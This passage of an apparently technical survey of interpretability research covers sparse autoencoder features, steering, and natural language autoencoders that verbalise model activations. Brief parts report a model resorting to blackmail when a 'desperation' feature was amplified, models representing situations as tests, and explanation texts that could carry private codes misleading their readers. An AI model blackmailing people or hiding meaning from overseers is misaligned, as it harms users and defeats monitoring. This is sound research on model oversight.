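Caraker and colleagues' theorem is harder to apply to decompositions of a single network, because it compares different trained models. The analogue below compares different decompositions of one network, such as the dictionaries that SAEs learn from different seeds. It is an inference from their proof, not a published theorem.

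Suppose a layer has two neurons, and two dictionaries describe its activations. The first has a feature for legal language, with direction (1, 0), and one for money, with direction (0, 1). The second has a feature for contracts, with direction (2, 1), and one for invoices, with direction (1, 2). (The directions aren't scaled to length 1, to keep the numbers simple.) A token produces the activation (4, 5). This is 4 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0, 1) in the first dictionary and 1 × (2, 1) + 2 × (1, 2) in the second. Both descriptions are exact and use two features. The same is true of every activation whose direction lies between (2, 1) and (1, 2). If all the layer's activations lie there, the training loss of a top-k SAE with *k* = 2 doesn't favor either dictionary.

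Suppose a later layer reads the first neuron, whose value is 4, and an auditor asks whether a single feature supplies this whole signal. In the legal-and-money dictionary, one feature does, but in the contracts-and-invoices dictionary, each of the two features supplies 2. The dictionaries are equally accurate, so either answer contradicts one of them. No report can therefore answer every question of this kind and also be consistent with every dictionary that fits equally well.

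How much this matters depends on which premises of the original theorem still hold. One premise, that rivals exist, holds in some cases. Nelson and colleagues prove that there are dictionaries for which every accurate encoder has a rival that meets the same sparsity limit and error tolerance but activates different features on some inputs. Their construction puts two pairs of directions in one plane, much like the example. But their proof shows only that such dictionaries exist, not that trained SAEs learn them. Finding different features when training with different seeds doesn't prove that they do, since the runs may have stopped at solutions that are not equally good.

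Other results rule out rival descriptions under stricter conditions. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains one based on the spark of a dictionary, which is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than 2*m*, no activation has two different exact descriptions with *m* or fewer active features. Pooling the four directions in the example gives a spark of 3, because any three directions in a plane are dependent. Uniqueness with two active features would need a spark of at least 5. Computing the spark of a large dictionary is intractable in general. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) points out that much of the related theory also assumes the data came from a sparse mixture of true directions, and nobody knows whether a language model's activations did.

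Nelson and colleagues' own uniqueness theorem shows that two accurate SAEs nearly agree under conditions that are easier to measure. When they checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, they found that their original assumption about the diversity of the data was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one.

The premise that any fixed choice must be wrong about something fails outright for a single network. In the loan example, a ranking that puts income first is false of the second model. With one network, an analyst could adopt a rule such as "choose the dictionary whose directions are furthest apart" and always report legal language and money. That report would be exact, repeatable and decisive, and although it would hide an arbitrary choice, it would contain no false claims about the activations. Accurate reconstruction and stability are therefore compatible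 here, and the contradiction returns only if the report must also avoid claims that depend on the arbitrary choice.

Adding another test can also break a tie between dictionaries. With directions scaled to length 1, the feature strengths add up to 9 in the legal-and-money dictionary and about 6.7 in the contracts-and-invoices dictionary, so the usual SAE sparsity penalty would favor contracts and invoices. An intervention test might favor legal language and money, if later layers use the two neurons separately and for different purposes. The intervention test is the better basis for choosing if the goal is to learn what the network computes.

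If no relevant test favors one dictionary over the other, the analyst can report only what the two share. In both, the activations lie in this plane, this token's activation is (4, 5), the signal to the later layer is 4, and removing the whole plane would reduce that signal to 0. None of these statements depends on the choice of dictionary, so the impossibility doesn't apply to them. But this report has no list of named features, and a plane is harder to read than two labels. The amount of useful structure that remains also varies. If rival dictionaries shared only the full space of activations, reporting that space would not decompose the network at all.

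### Is there a theorem about all four goals?

Newer theorems address the conflict between faithfulness and legibility, which attribution research mostly left alone. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes something. An explanation simpler than the model must give a different output on at least one input. If it matched the model everywhere, it would be a program for the same function, so the model would be no more complex than the explanation. This result is nearly true by definition, and it allows the two to differ on only one input in a trillion. Rao also proves that explanations of a model's behaviour in a limited region can be much simpler than explanations of the whole. If a model's output can't change faster than some fixed rate, the complexity of explaining it to within an error of ε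 grows exponentially with the number of input variables and polynomially with 1/ε.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a more informative limit. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to compute the model's output probabilities to any precision. Leaving out small terms, their inequality is

average surprise + average length of explanation ≥ average complexity of the correct outputs.

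All three quantities are in bits. Surprise is −log₂ of the probability the model gives to the correct output, and complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces that output from the input. Anyone who has the explanation can compute the model's probabilities and use them to encode the output in about as many bits as its surprise. The explanation and this code together determine the output, so their combined length can't be less than the complexity.

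For example, suppose the right response to a prompt is a particular poem that can't be compressed below 5,000 bits, and the model recites it with near certainty. The surprise is close to 0, so a completely faithful explanation needs about 5,000 bits and in effect has to contain the poem. If the model instead gave the poem a low probability, with a surprise of 4,900 bits, the explanation might need only 100 bits. The limit is therefore strict where a model has learned a lot and weak where its outputs are mostly chance. Nobody can calculate this limit for a real system, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable.

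This theorem applies to one fixed model, unlike Caraker and colleagues' result. Suzuki and Wang note that it also covers explanations of a model's internal states if one counts those states as part of the output. When researchers kept every neuron or weight component, the account was exact or nearly exact but far too long to read, which is consistent with the theorem. The theorem doesn't limit explanations that are only partly faithful. Suzuki and Wang leave those to future work.

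None of these results covers all four goals. The table shows what each one means by the goals it does cover.

| Result | Faithfulness | Legibility | Usefulness | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caraker and colleagues | Ranking matches each model's scores | – | – | Same ranking after retraining |
| Bilodeau and colleagues | Scores add up to the output | – | Score predicts the effect of a change | – |
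| Fokkema and colleagues | – | – | Advice points to a change that works | Similar inputs get similar advice |
| Nelson and colleagues | Small reconstruction error | At most *k* active features | – | Same active features from every accurate encoder |
| Rao | No error, or error within a set limit | Short program | – | – |
| Suzuki and Wang | Exact output probabilities | Short text | – | – |

The rows can't be combined into one larger theorem, because the same goal has a different definition in almost every row. There are also results showing that some goals can be met together. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, an explanation that is both faithful and useful must exist if explanations can give rise to a nearly optimal model.

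If a theorem shows that a model's behaviour is too complex for any explanation to be both short and completely faithful, then no explanation can meet both goals and also be useful and stable. But few people need an explanation that gets every output probability right. If an explanation may be slightly wrong, Rao's bounds relate its simplicity to the permitted error, but only for functions that change at a limited rate. None of the theorems in the table establishes how much usefulness or stability such an explanation must lose.

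## Do readable features also make useful ones?

No theorem establishes how closely a feature's readability is related to its usefulness, so the evidence has to come from experiments. People who steer models with SAEs usually choose a feature by its description. If the description is "cake", they expect the model to write about cake when they turn the feature up. Wang and colleagues tested whether SAEs with more readable features steer better. They trained 90 SAEs, one for each combination of five designs, six sparsity levels (L0 from about 50 to 820) and three language models: Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B.

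### Ranking 90 SAEs twice

An SAE's readability score was the average automated interpretability score of 100 of its features. Each of those features was then used to steer the model on ten instructions, five for choosing the steering strength and five for calculating the steering score.

They compared the two scores using Kendall's rank coefficient, which depends only on order. For every pair of SAEs, one checks whether the more readable SAE also steers better. If there are no ties, the coefficient is

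τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs.

Suppose four SAEs have readability scores of 0.70, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85, and steering scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.25. Five of the six pairs of SAEs are in the same order on both scores, and only the middle two SAEs are reversed, so Kendall's τ is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. A τ of 1 means the two orders are identical, −1 means they are opposite, and unrelated scores give about 0.

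Across all 90 SAEs, τ was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the more readable SAE in a pair therefore steered better about 65% of the time. The link was strongest in the sparsest SAEs:

| L0 (approximate) | τ |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 |
| 80 | 0.35 |
| 160 | 0.18 |
| 320 | 0.18 |
| 520 | −0.22 |
| 820 | −0.05 |

Each row covers only 15 SAEs, so if the scores were unrelated, the coefficient would still fall between about −0.37 and 0.37 in 95% of cases. Wang and colleagues call this range a confidence interval, but it shows what to expect by chance, not the uncertainty around each result. Only the coefficient of 0.54 falls outside this range. The data support a link in very sparse SAEs, but they can't show that the link disappears or reverses in dense ones.

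Language models assign both scores, and both scores depend on the same feature descriptions. GPT-4o-mini judges the steered text partly by whether it contains the described concept. A wrong description would lower both scores, so part of the correlation may reflect the quality of the descriptions rather than the features. The readability test is also easy to pass. It uses 14 passages, ten of them random, so a judge that always answered "none" would score 10/14, or 0.71, on a feature that fires in none of the random ones.

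### What a feature reads and what it writes

The automated interpretability score depends only on when a feature fires, so a feature could get a perfect score and still write in a direction that has no effect on later layers.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) describe two features from Gemma 2. One fires on forms of the word "primary". Turning it up moderately has no clear effect on the text, and turning it up a lot makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The other promotes the word "hair", although "hair" is not among the tokens that activate it most. Turning it up by the right amount makes the model write a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

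Arad and colleagues measure this difference with two scores. They list the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder direction would promote most if it went straight to the model's output. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature on a neutral prompt and measure how likely the model then is to produce a token from the list. In the first half of the network, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and few features scored highly on both.

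A feature with a low input score can still be readable. Anyone can name the "hair" feature from its effect on the output. Readability and usefulness appear to conflict here because the descriptions cover only what activates each feature.

An accurate description of when a feature fires can still be misleading about what the feature does. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied features that fire when a model points out that it is an AI. Turning them up changed the models' style in other ways, giving Qwen3-1.7B a contemplative voice and Gemma-2-2B a collective "we". They also found three features that the model could do without individually, but suppressing all three together reduced its answers on unrelated tasks to placeholder text. Testing features one at a time can therefore miss their joint effects.

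In some networks, the features that detect something in the input are also good for steering the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) added a red light, a stop sign or a pedestrian to road images. Turning up the features that responded strongly to these edits tended to change braking in the expected direction. The link may be closer here because a red light is a reason to brake, whereas reading the word "primary" is seldom a reason to write it.

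### Choosing features by their effect

If many readable features don't steer, an analyst can look for the ones that do. Wang and colleagues give the model the words "From my experience," and record the probability *p* of its most likely next token. They then amplify one feature and calculate

Δ = −log *p*(after) + log *p*(before).

If the probability rises from 0.20 to 0.60, Δ is 0.51 − 1.61, or −1.10. The method favors features with a large Δ in either direction and doesn't use their descriptions.

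| Features used for steering | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Chosen by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Chosen by Δ | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.52% over selection by output score, but the scores in the table imply only about 30%. The larger figure seems to be the difference in percentage points between two improvements over using all the features, about 128% for selection by Δ and about 75% for selection by output score. They also tried several subsets of features for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, so some of the gain may come from choosing the subset after seeing the results.

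Readability didn't predict the percentage by which selection improved an SAE's steering score (τ = −0.07, with a confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.07). More readable SAEs may still steer better after selection, because this coefficient doesn't compare readability with the new scores. Suppose selection raises a readable SAE's score from 0.20 to 0.40 and a less readable one's from 0.10 to 0.20. Both improve by 100%, but the readable SAE still scores twice as high.

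A feature's connections to later features also help predict whether it will steer. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner at Anthropic, 2026) examines two features that fire on "green" and promote green-related words. Both were active when a model answered a question about the colour of grass. One connects to later features for naming colours, and turning it down changed the answer from green to red. The other connects to later features for the colour codes programmers use. Turning it down had no effect on the answer about grass, but when the model was asked for the code for green, turning it down made the model give the code for blue. Whether a feature is useful for steering therefore depends on the prompt as well as the feature.

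Goel and colleagues then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a particular prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to change the answer. A score of 0 means Claude always ranked the right feature first, and guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Score (lower is better) |
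|---|---|
| Passages that activate it | 0.457 |
| Passages and the words it promotes directly | 0.446 |
| Passages and its downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The standard information was barely better than guessing, but Goel and colleagues deliberately chose features that looked alike, so this result overstates the usual problem. They describe the gain from downstream connections as modest and the work as preliminary. In one safety test, only one of several "desperation" features had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it. It was also the only one that made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail when they amplified it.

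*Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that a feature needs a smaller push to make a model refuse a request when many other features in the dictionary have similar directions, because the push also acts along those directions. According to *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), choosing features only by how strongly they correlate with a behaviour is not the best way to steer it.

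### The negative results of early 2025

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods for detecting a concept in text and steering a model towards it. It used 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from published descriptions of the SAEs' own features, which should have helped the SAEs.

One of the simplest competing methods was difference in means, which takes the average activation on passages that contain the concept and subtracts the average on passages that don't. If the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), the concept's direction is (2, 0). Another was a linear probe, a classifier trained on activations from labelled passages. A new method, ReFT-r1, trained a single direction jointly for detection and steering.

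The detection score is the probability that a passage with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Steering scores run from 0 to 2.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled passages | 0.917 | 0.157 |
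| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Using labelled passages to choose SAE features made detection much better but steering slightly worse. The linear probe was excellent at detection but steered worse than the SAEs, so other methods can also have a gap between the two. ReFT-r1 found directions that did fairly well at both, which suggests the gap isn't inevitable. Wu, Arora and colleagues attribute part of the SAEs' poor performance to the features' automatically written descriptions, which tended to focus on particular tokens and miss broader ideas.

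Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar problems in March 2025. They wanted to detect harmful requests, even those disguised with kinds of jailbreak absent from the training data. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect on the new jailbreaks, scoring above 0.999. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. A detector using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks, and training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team had expected a detector built from a few SAE features to generalise well, because it would have less room to learn accidental patterns.

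The SAE's features left out some of the relevant information. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions scored 0.048 lower on the new jailbreaks than one trained on the original activations. But Smith and colleagues couldn't tell whether the SAE had missed a concept that the model uses or whether the model has no single concept of harmful intent. They gave SAE research a lower priority, partly because other teams had found the same pattern. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni, Josh Engels and colleagues found that adding SAEs to a set of simpler detectors brought no consistent improvement across 113 classification tasks. They also concluded that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for performance on practical tasks.

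### What later work changed

Choosing features better has since narrowed the steering gap. When Arad and colleagues kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1, SAEs scored 0.546 and 0.470 at the two layers of Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in *AxBench*. Only part of this gain came from the filter, since their rerun without it already scored 0.293 and 0.387. The filter also removed concepts whose features had low output scores, while the other methods were tested on every concept. Prompting still scored higher, at about 1.07.

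Better descriptions also help. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) matched features to the tags people had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". A feature matched a tag if it fired on a large enough share of the tokens in posts with that tag and seldom did so in other posts. On several forums, the matched features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA, a small trained adapter, but less well than prompting.

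Jørgensen and Hansen also filtered features by output score, but leaving out that step made little difference. Features chosen only for what they detect still steered well. This seems to contradict Arad and colleagues, but the two teams measured detection differently. Arad and colleagues' input score depends on single tokens, while Jørgensen and Hansen looked for features that keep firing throughout a post. A feature that tracks a topic may be more likely to affect what the model writes next than one that responds to a word. Contrary to Wang and colleagues, Jørgensen and Hansen also found that sparsity mattered little. Their test was selective, since they used only tags with at least 50 posts and kept the 50 best matches from each forum.

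### Finding concepts nobody has named

In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that the negative results come from testing SAEs on the wrong kind of task. In detection, steering and unlearning, the researcher names the concept in advance, and many methods can use that information. They argue that SAEs are more helpful when the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for, as in an audit for unexpected behaviour.

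In one of their examples, researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of news headlines, picked the features that best predicted how many readers clicked on each headline, and had a language model describe those features. Each description became a hypothesis, such as that headlines about a certain subject get more clicks. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or using topic models, and human raters found them more helpful. In another example, features similar to those of an SAE showed that a model writing a rhyming couplet represented "rabbit" as a possible rhyme before it began the second line, and further interventions confirmed this.

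Unreliable features do less harm when researchers use them to generate hypotheses than when they use them as detectors. Suppose a feature described as "protests" misses a third of the headlines about protests. It can still suggest a hypothesis, which the researcher can then test without the SAE by labeling every headline for protests directly.

That check can catch a false lead, but it can't reveal a concept that the SAE has no feature for. This risk is serious if rare concepts matter, because most SAE designs missed many concepts in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial test. Using SAEs for discovery also needs to be compared with simpler methods. Smith and colleagues used SAE features to notice that only their harmless examples contained questions, a flaw that would have misled their probe. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found similar flaws in other datasets without using SAEs.

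### A conflict or a weak correlation?

None of these experiments shows that making features more readable makes them less useful. Across 90 SAEs, the overall correlation between readability and usefulness is positive, and the negative coefficients are within the range of chance. Jørgensen and Hansen improved steering by finding features that matched human labels more closely. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports that an SAE with better features also had the smallest side effects as steering strength increased.

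The evidence suggests that readability and usefulness are weakly correlated. The usual readability score probably understates the correlation, because it doesn't measure a feature's effect on the model's later computation. How much readability matters depends on the task. An analyst can steer a model with a feature that has no description, and a linear probe can detect harmful requests without a description. In discovery, readability is part of what makes a feature useful, because researchers can't get a testable hypothesis from a feature that nobody can describe.

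## What is lost when the explanation is written in plain language?

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) describe an activation in ordinary sentences, so nobody has to work out afterwards what a feature means. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) developed the method at Anthropic and tested it on Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. NLAs produce the most readable explanations available, but many of the sentences are false.

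### A round trip through text

An NLA consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a prompt in which the activation takes the place of one token, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and tries to output the original activation. With *h* for the activation, *z* for the text and AR(*z*) for the reconstructor's output, training minimises

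loss = average of ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖².

The usual score is the share of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of this loss to the loss from always guessing the average activation. If that guess has a loss of 0.50 and the NLA has a loss of 0.15, the NLA explains 70% of the variance.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent, but the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning because no gradient passes back through a choice of words. In the NLAs for open models, the verbaliser writes several explanations of the same activation and gets more reward for those that lead to a smaller reconstruction error. If three explanations give errors of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, training makes text like the third more likely and text like the first less likely.

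This loss does not reward text for being true, or even readable. In some early runs, the verbaliser began producing garbled text while the reconstruction kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore train both models on summaries before reinforcement learning. Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages that stop at random points and summarises what a language model would need to keep track of to predict the next words. The verbaliser learns to write these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. NLAs typically explain 30–40% of the variance at this stage and 60–80% after reinforcement learning. A penalty keeps the verbaliser close to its starting point during reinforcement learning.

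The summaries and the penalty make the text readable. Claude wrote the summaries without seeing any activations, so they are guesses about what the model represents. The loss also treats all variance alike. If a hidden intention took up only a tiny part of an activation, leaving it out of the text would barely raise the loss.

### Evidence that the text reflects the model

One test reused the couplet whose first line ends with "grab it", which an earlier model had planned to rhyme with "rabbit". At the end of that line, the NLA's explanation suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was making the same plan. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one output from the other and added the difference to the model's activation at that token. When they scaled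 the difference up enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

This result shows that the reconstructor can turn words into directions that affect the model. It is weaker evidence that the original explanation was true, because a direction made from text about mice might promote the word "mouse" in any poem. A second edit avoids this problem because it named no particular answer. A system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Claude nearly always gave an even number. Replacing "reward" with "penalty" in the explanation produced a direction that made odd answers more common. But the behaviour was fragile and did not seem to reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

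The best case study ended in a finding that researchers could check. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one transcript, the explanations referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt, and the model still answered in Russian when the experimenters changed "vodka" to "champagne". Similar early references to the language of the answer appeared in transcripts where the model answered in Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The team suspected faulty training examples, and later found some in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

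NLAs also seem to detect when a model represents its situation as a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports signs of this in the explanations for 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark and under 1% of ordinary conversations. The rate rose when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered the model towards that idea and fell when they steered it away. But the rate isn't a calibrated probability. In a blackmail scenario, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than the model did in its own written remarks, probably because the NLA read only 50 tokens from each long response.

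### Invented details

An explanation of the rabbit couplet included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which is not in the prompt. Errors like this usually fit the subject. For a passage about Korean royal history, an explanation might include a king or chronicle that is from the right dynasty but not in the passage. With the Opus 4.6 NLA, 64% of claims about a text's theme were correct, compared with 28% of claims about a named person or thing and 24% of claims about other details.

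In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that between 76% and 93% of the claims made by the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. Yet a language model that saw only the explanation could pick the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. The 76% to 93% range overstates how many claims are false, because a correct claim about a rhyme the model is planning would also have no support in the text so far.

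This may happen partly because the activation doesn't contain the details. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found that simple classifiers recovered specific facts from the activations of Qwen-2.5-7B about a third as accurately as the general subject. The summaries used to prepare an NLA are full of quotations and names. A verbaliser that learns to write in that style has to make up such details when the activation lacks them.

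Claims that recur in the explanations of neighbouring tokens are more often true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explained each of the last ten tokens separately and checked which claims about the final token had also appeared earlier. The likely reason is that a fact about the passage is reflected in many activations, while the verbaliser guesses an invented detail anew for each token. Suppose a quarter of claims are true, and the explanation of a neighbouring token repeats a true claim 60% of the time and a false one 10% of the time. A claim that one neighbour repeats then has a 67% chance of being true, and a claim that two neighbours repeat has a 92% chance. Those figures hold only if the guesses are independent, but a verbaliser may well give the same wrong name several times.

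### Identifying an activation without describing it

The false claims can still help the reconstructor. The name of a Joseon king indicates that the passage is about Korean history, even if the passage never mentions that king. Šekrst and Geld's central objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) is that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly.

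Dingeto tested how much individual claims matter by replacing one at a time with a false alternative and running the reconstructor again. The replacement made a clear difference for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims from the released Qwen NLA. This is a lower bound, because in a control the method recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the main test missed true effects at the same rate, the corrected share would still be only about 7%. Reconstruction worked after paraphrasing but got much worse when Dingeto masked the content words, so most of the score seems to come from the general subject.

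Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will learn the truth. Suppose a verbaliser swaps the words "dog" and "cat" in its text, and its reconstructor swaps them back before rebuilding the activation. The reconstructions are exactly as good as before, but the text now misleads its reader. The same argument works for any one-to-one change of wording. It shows that such autoencoders are possible, but not that training produces them.

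Evidence is mixed on whether training produces private codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French, and reconstruction got only slightly worse. Denamganaï tested reconstructors from two different NLAs on each other's explanations, and found some private conventions in the NLA for Gemma-3-12B but not in the one for Qwen2.5-7B. In Dingeto's artificial tasks, where the true content of every activation was known, all five standard training runs produced codes in which false wording carried information that only the matching reconstructor could use.

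Denamganaï also measured how much a reader gains from an NLA explanation. A language model read the explanation and had to pick the true account of a conversation from nine candidates, eight of which were copies of the true account with one or two claims changed. Gains are scaled so that 0% matches a baseline with mismatched evidence and 100% is a perfect ranking. The reader's gain was 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, compared with 92–100% when it saw the conversation itself. Telling which conversation an explanation came from was much easier, with gains of 58–74% for Qwen.

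Someone who can read the conversation doesn't need an NLA to learn what it contains. NLAs would be more valuable for revealing facts about the model's own processing, so Denamganaï also tested whether explanations revealed that a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer. The explanations never mentioned the hint, even though a linear probe could detect its effect on the answer from the activation.

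### Asking questions instead

An activation oracle answers specific questions about an activation. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (*Activation Oracles*, 2025) trained theirs on about a million examples with known answers. These included questions about instructions hidden from the oracle, yes-or-no questions about a text, and questions about which words came just before or after the activation. The researchers scale each activation and add it to the oracle's own activations at a placeholder token, so the prompt can contain both the activation and an ordinary question.

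The oracles worked on models unlike those in their training. In one test, 20 models had each learned to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

Training an oracle on questions with known answers rewards accuracy in a way that NLA training does not, but only for the kinds of question that researchers can already answer. The wording of a question can also suggest an answer. If an auditor asks whether a model represents the user as Russian, the oracle can guess "yes" without using the activation. A mention of Russian from an NLA is stronger evidence because no question prompted it. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned NLAs into oracles, simple rewording of the questions changed scores by up to 10%.

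An oracle can also be right for the wrong reason. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that many successes came from inferring the nearby text and answering from that. It also reports answers too vague to be wrong, and details confidently made up when the oracle was asked for specifics. *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found a related fault in earlier verbalisers. In a test designed to separate the verbaliser's knowledge from that of the model under study, the descriptions reflected the verbaliser's knowledge. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is also weak evidence that the activation lacks it, since *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that can't put particular concepts into words even when the activation contains them.

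In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) improved the training data by writing questions about a model's upcoming reasoning, chosen so that the preceding text alone would not reveal the answers. Together with other changes, this raised a benchmark score from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance. The new oracles were less vague but still often invented details.

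### Free text or a fixed vocabulary

An SAE is limited to the features in its dictionary, whereas an NLA can describe any combination that English can express, such as a user who is writing in English but whose first language is Russian.

When the explanation is written in plain language, the analyst can't trace a claim back to its source in the activation. An SAE calculates each feature's strength from the activation with a simple formula, so the analyst can check where it came from. With an NLA, nobody can tell which part of the activation led to a given phrase, and the verbaliser, which is a full language model, may have inferred something that the activation doesn't contain. An NLA also takes far more compute to run, at about 500 tokens of text per activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

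Free text could in principle state causes, which a list of features can't, but in practice it almost never does. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) collected odd behaviours and tested which prompt edits removed them. Gemma-3-27B, for instance, misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the inputs were named "a" and "b" instead of "max" and "min". AI agents that tried to predict the effects of such edits were no more accurate with access to an NLA, an activation oracle or an SAE than with the transcript alone. The NLA's text usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but explicitly connected them for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

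That test covers ordinary behaviours whose causes are often visible in the prompt. NLAs did help agents find a deliberately hidden motive in an automated auditing test.

### How repeatable is the text?

A verbaliser chooses its words partly at random, so two explanations of the same activation can differ. An analyst can therefore sample several explanations and check whether they agree. On the secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues drew ten answers from an oracle and kept only the cases in which at least eight agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. Filtering removed nearly all the wrong answers but also more than half of the correct ones, leaving a correct answer in about 18% of all cases.

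Agreement between separately trained NLAs is harder to judge, because sentences have no cosine similarity threshold like the one used to match SAE features. The available comparisons suggest that NLAs with similar scores can produce different explanations. Lek and colleagues used Anthropic's method to train a new NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and compared it with the released version. Readers could answer questions about the source text about equally well from either NLA's explanations (79.7% for the new one and 79.4% for the released one), but 84% of the claims were unsupported in one set of explanations and 93% in the other.

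The choice of starting summaries matters much more. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which one NLA started from ordinary summaries and another from deliberately implausible ones. Reinforcement learning almost closed the gap in reconstruction, with the two explaining 70% and 68% of the variance, but a judge found 7.6% of the first NLA's claims plausible and only 0.7% of the second's.

### Does more training buy both reconstruction and truth?

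Training with the standard method doesn't make false claims rarer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected it to, since deleting a true claim hurts reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but in their NLAs the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat while the writing got worse. In the three NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. They report correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 between reconstruction and an index of faults, but that index combines unsupported claims with bad writing, and any two quantities that both rise during training will be correlated.

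Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the loss, which can fail to reward true information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and the text correctly describes it as horizontal, which leaves (1, 0) and (−1, 0). If the reconstructor guesses (1, 0), its squared error is 0 or 4, for an average of 2. The same guess without the text also has an average error of 2, so the loss does not reward the verbaliser for a true and informative statement.

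Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the text, and rewards text that helps remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies halfway between right and up, the word "horizontal" is enough to identify the original direction as right. The table compares the two methods on the same models.

| Model under study | Unsupported claims, standard | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Correct answers about the source, standard | Correct answers about the source, Flow-NLA |
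|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

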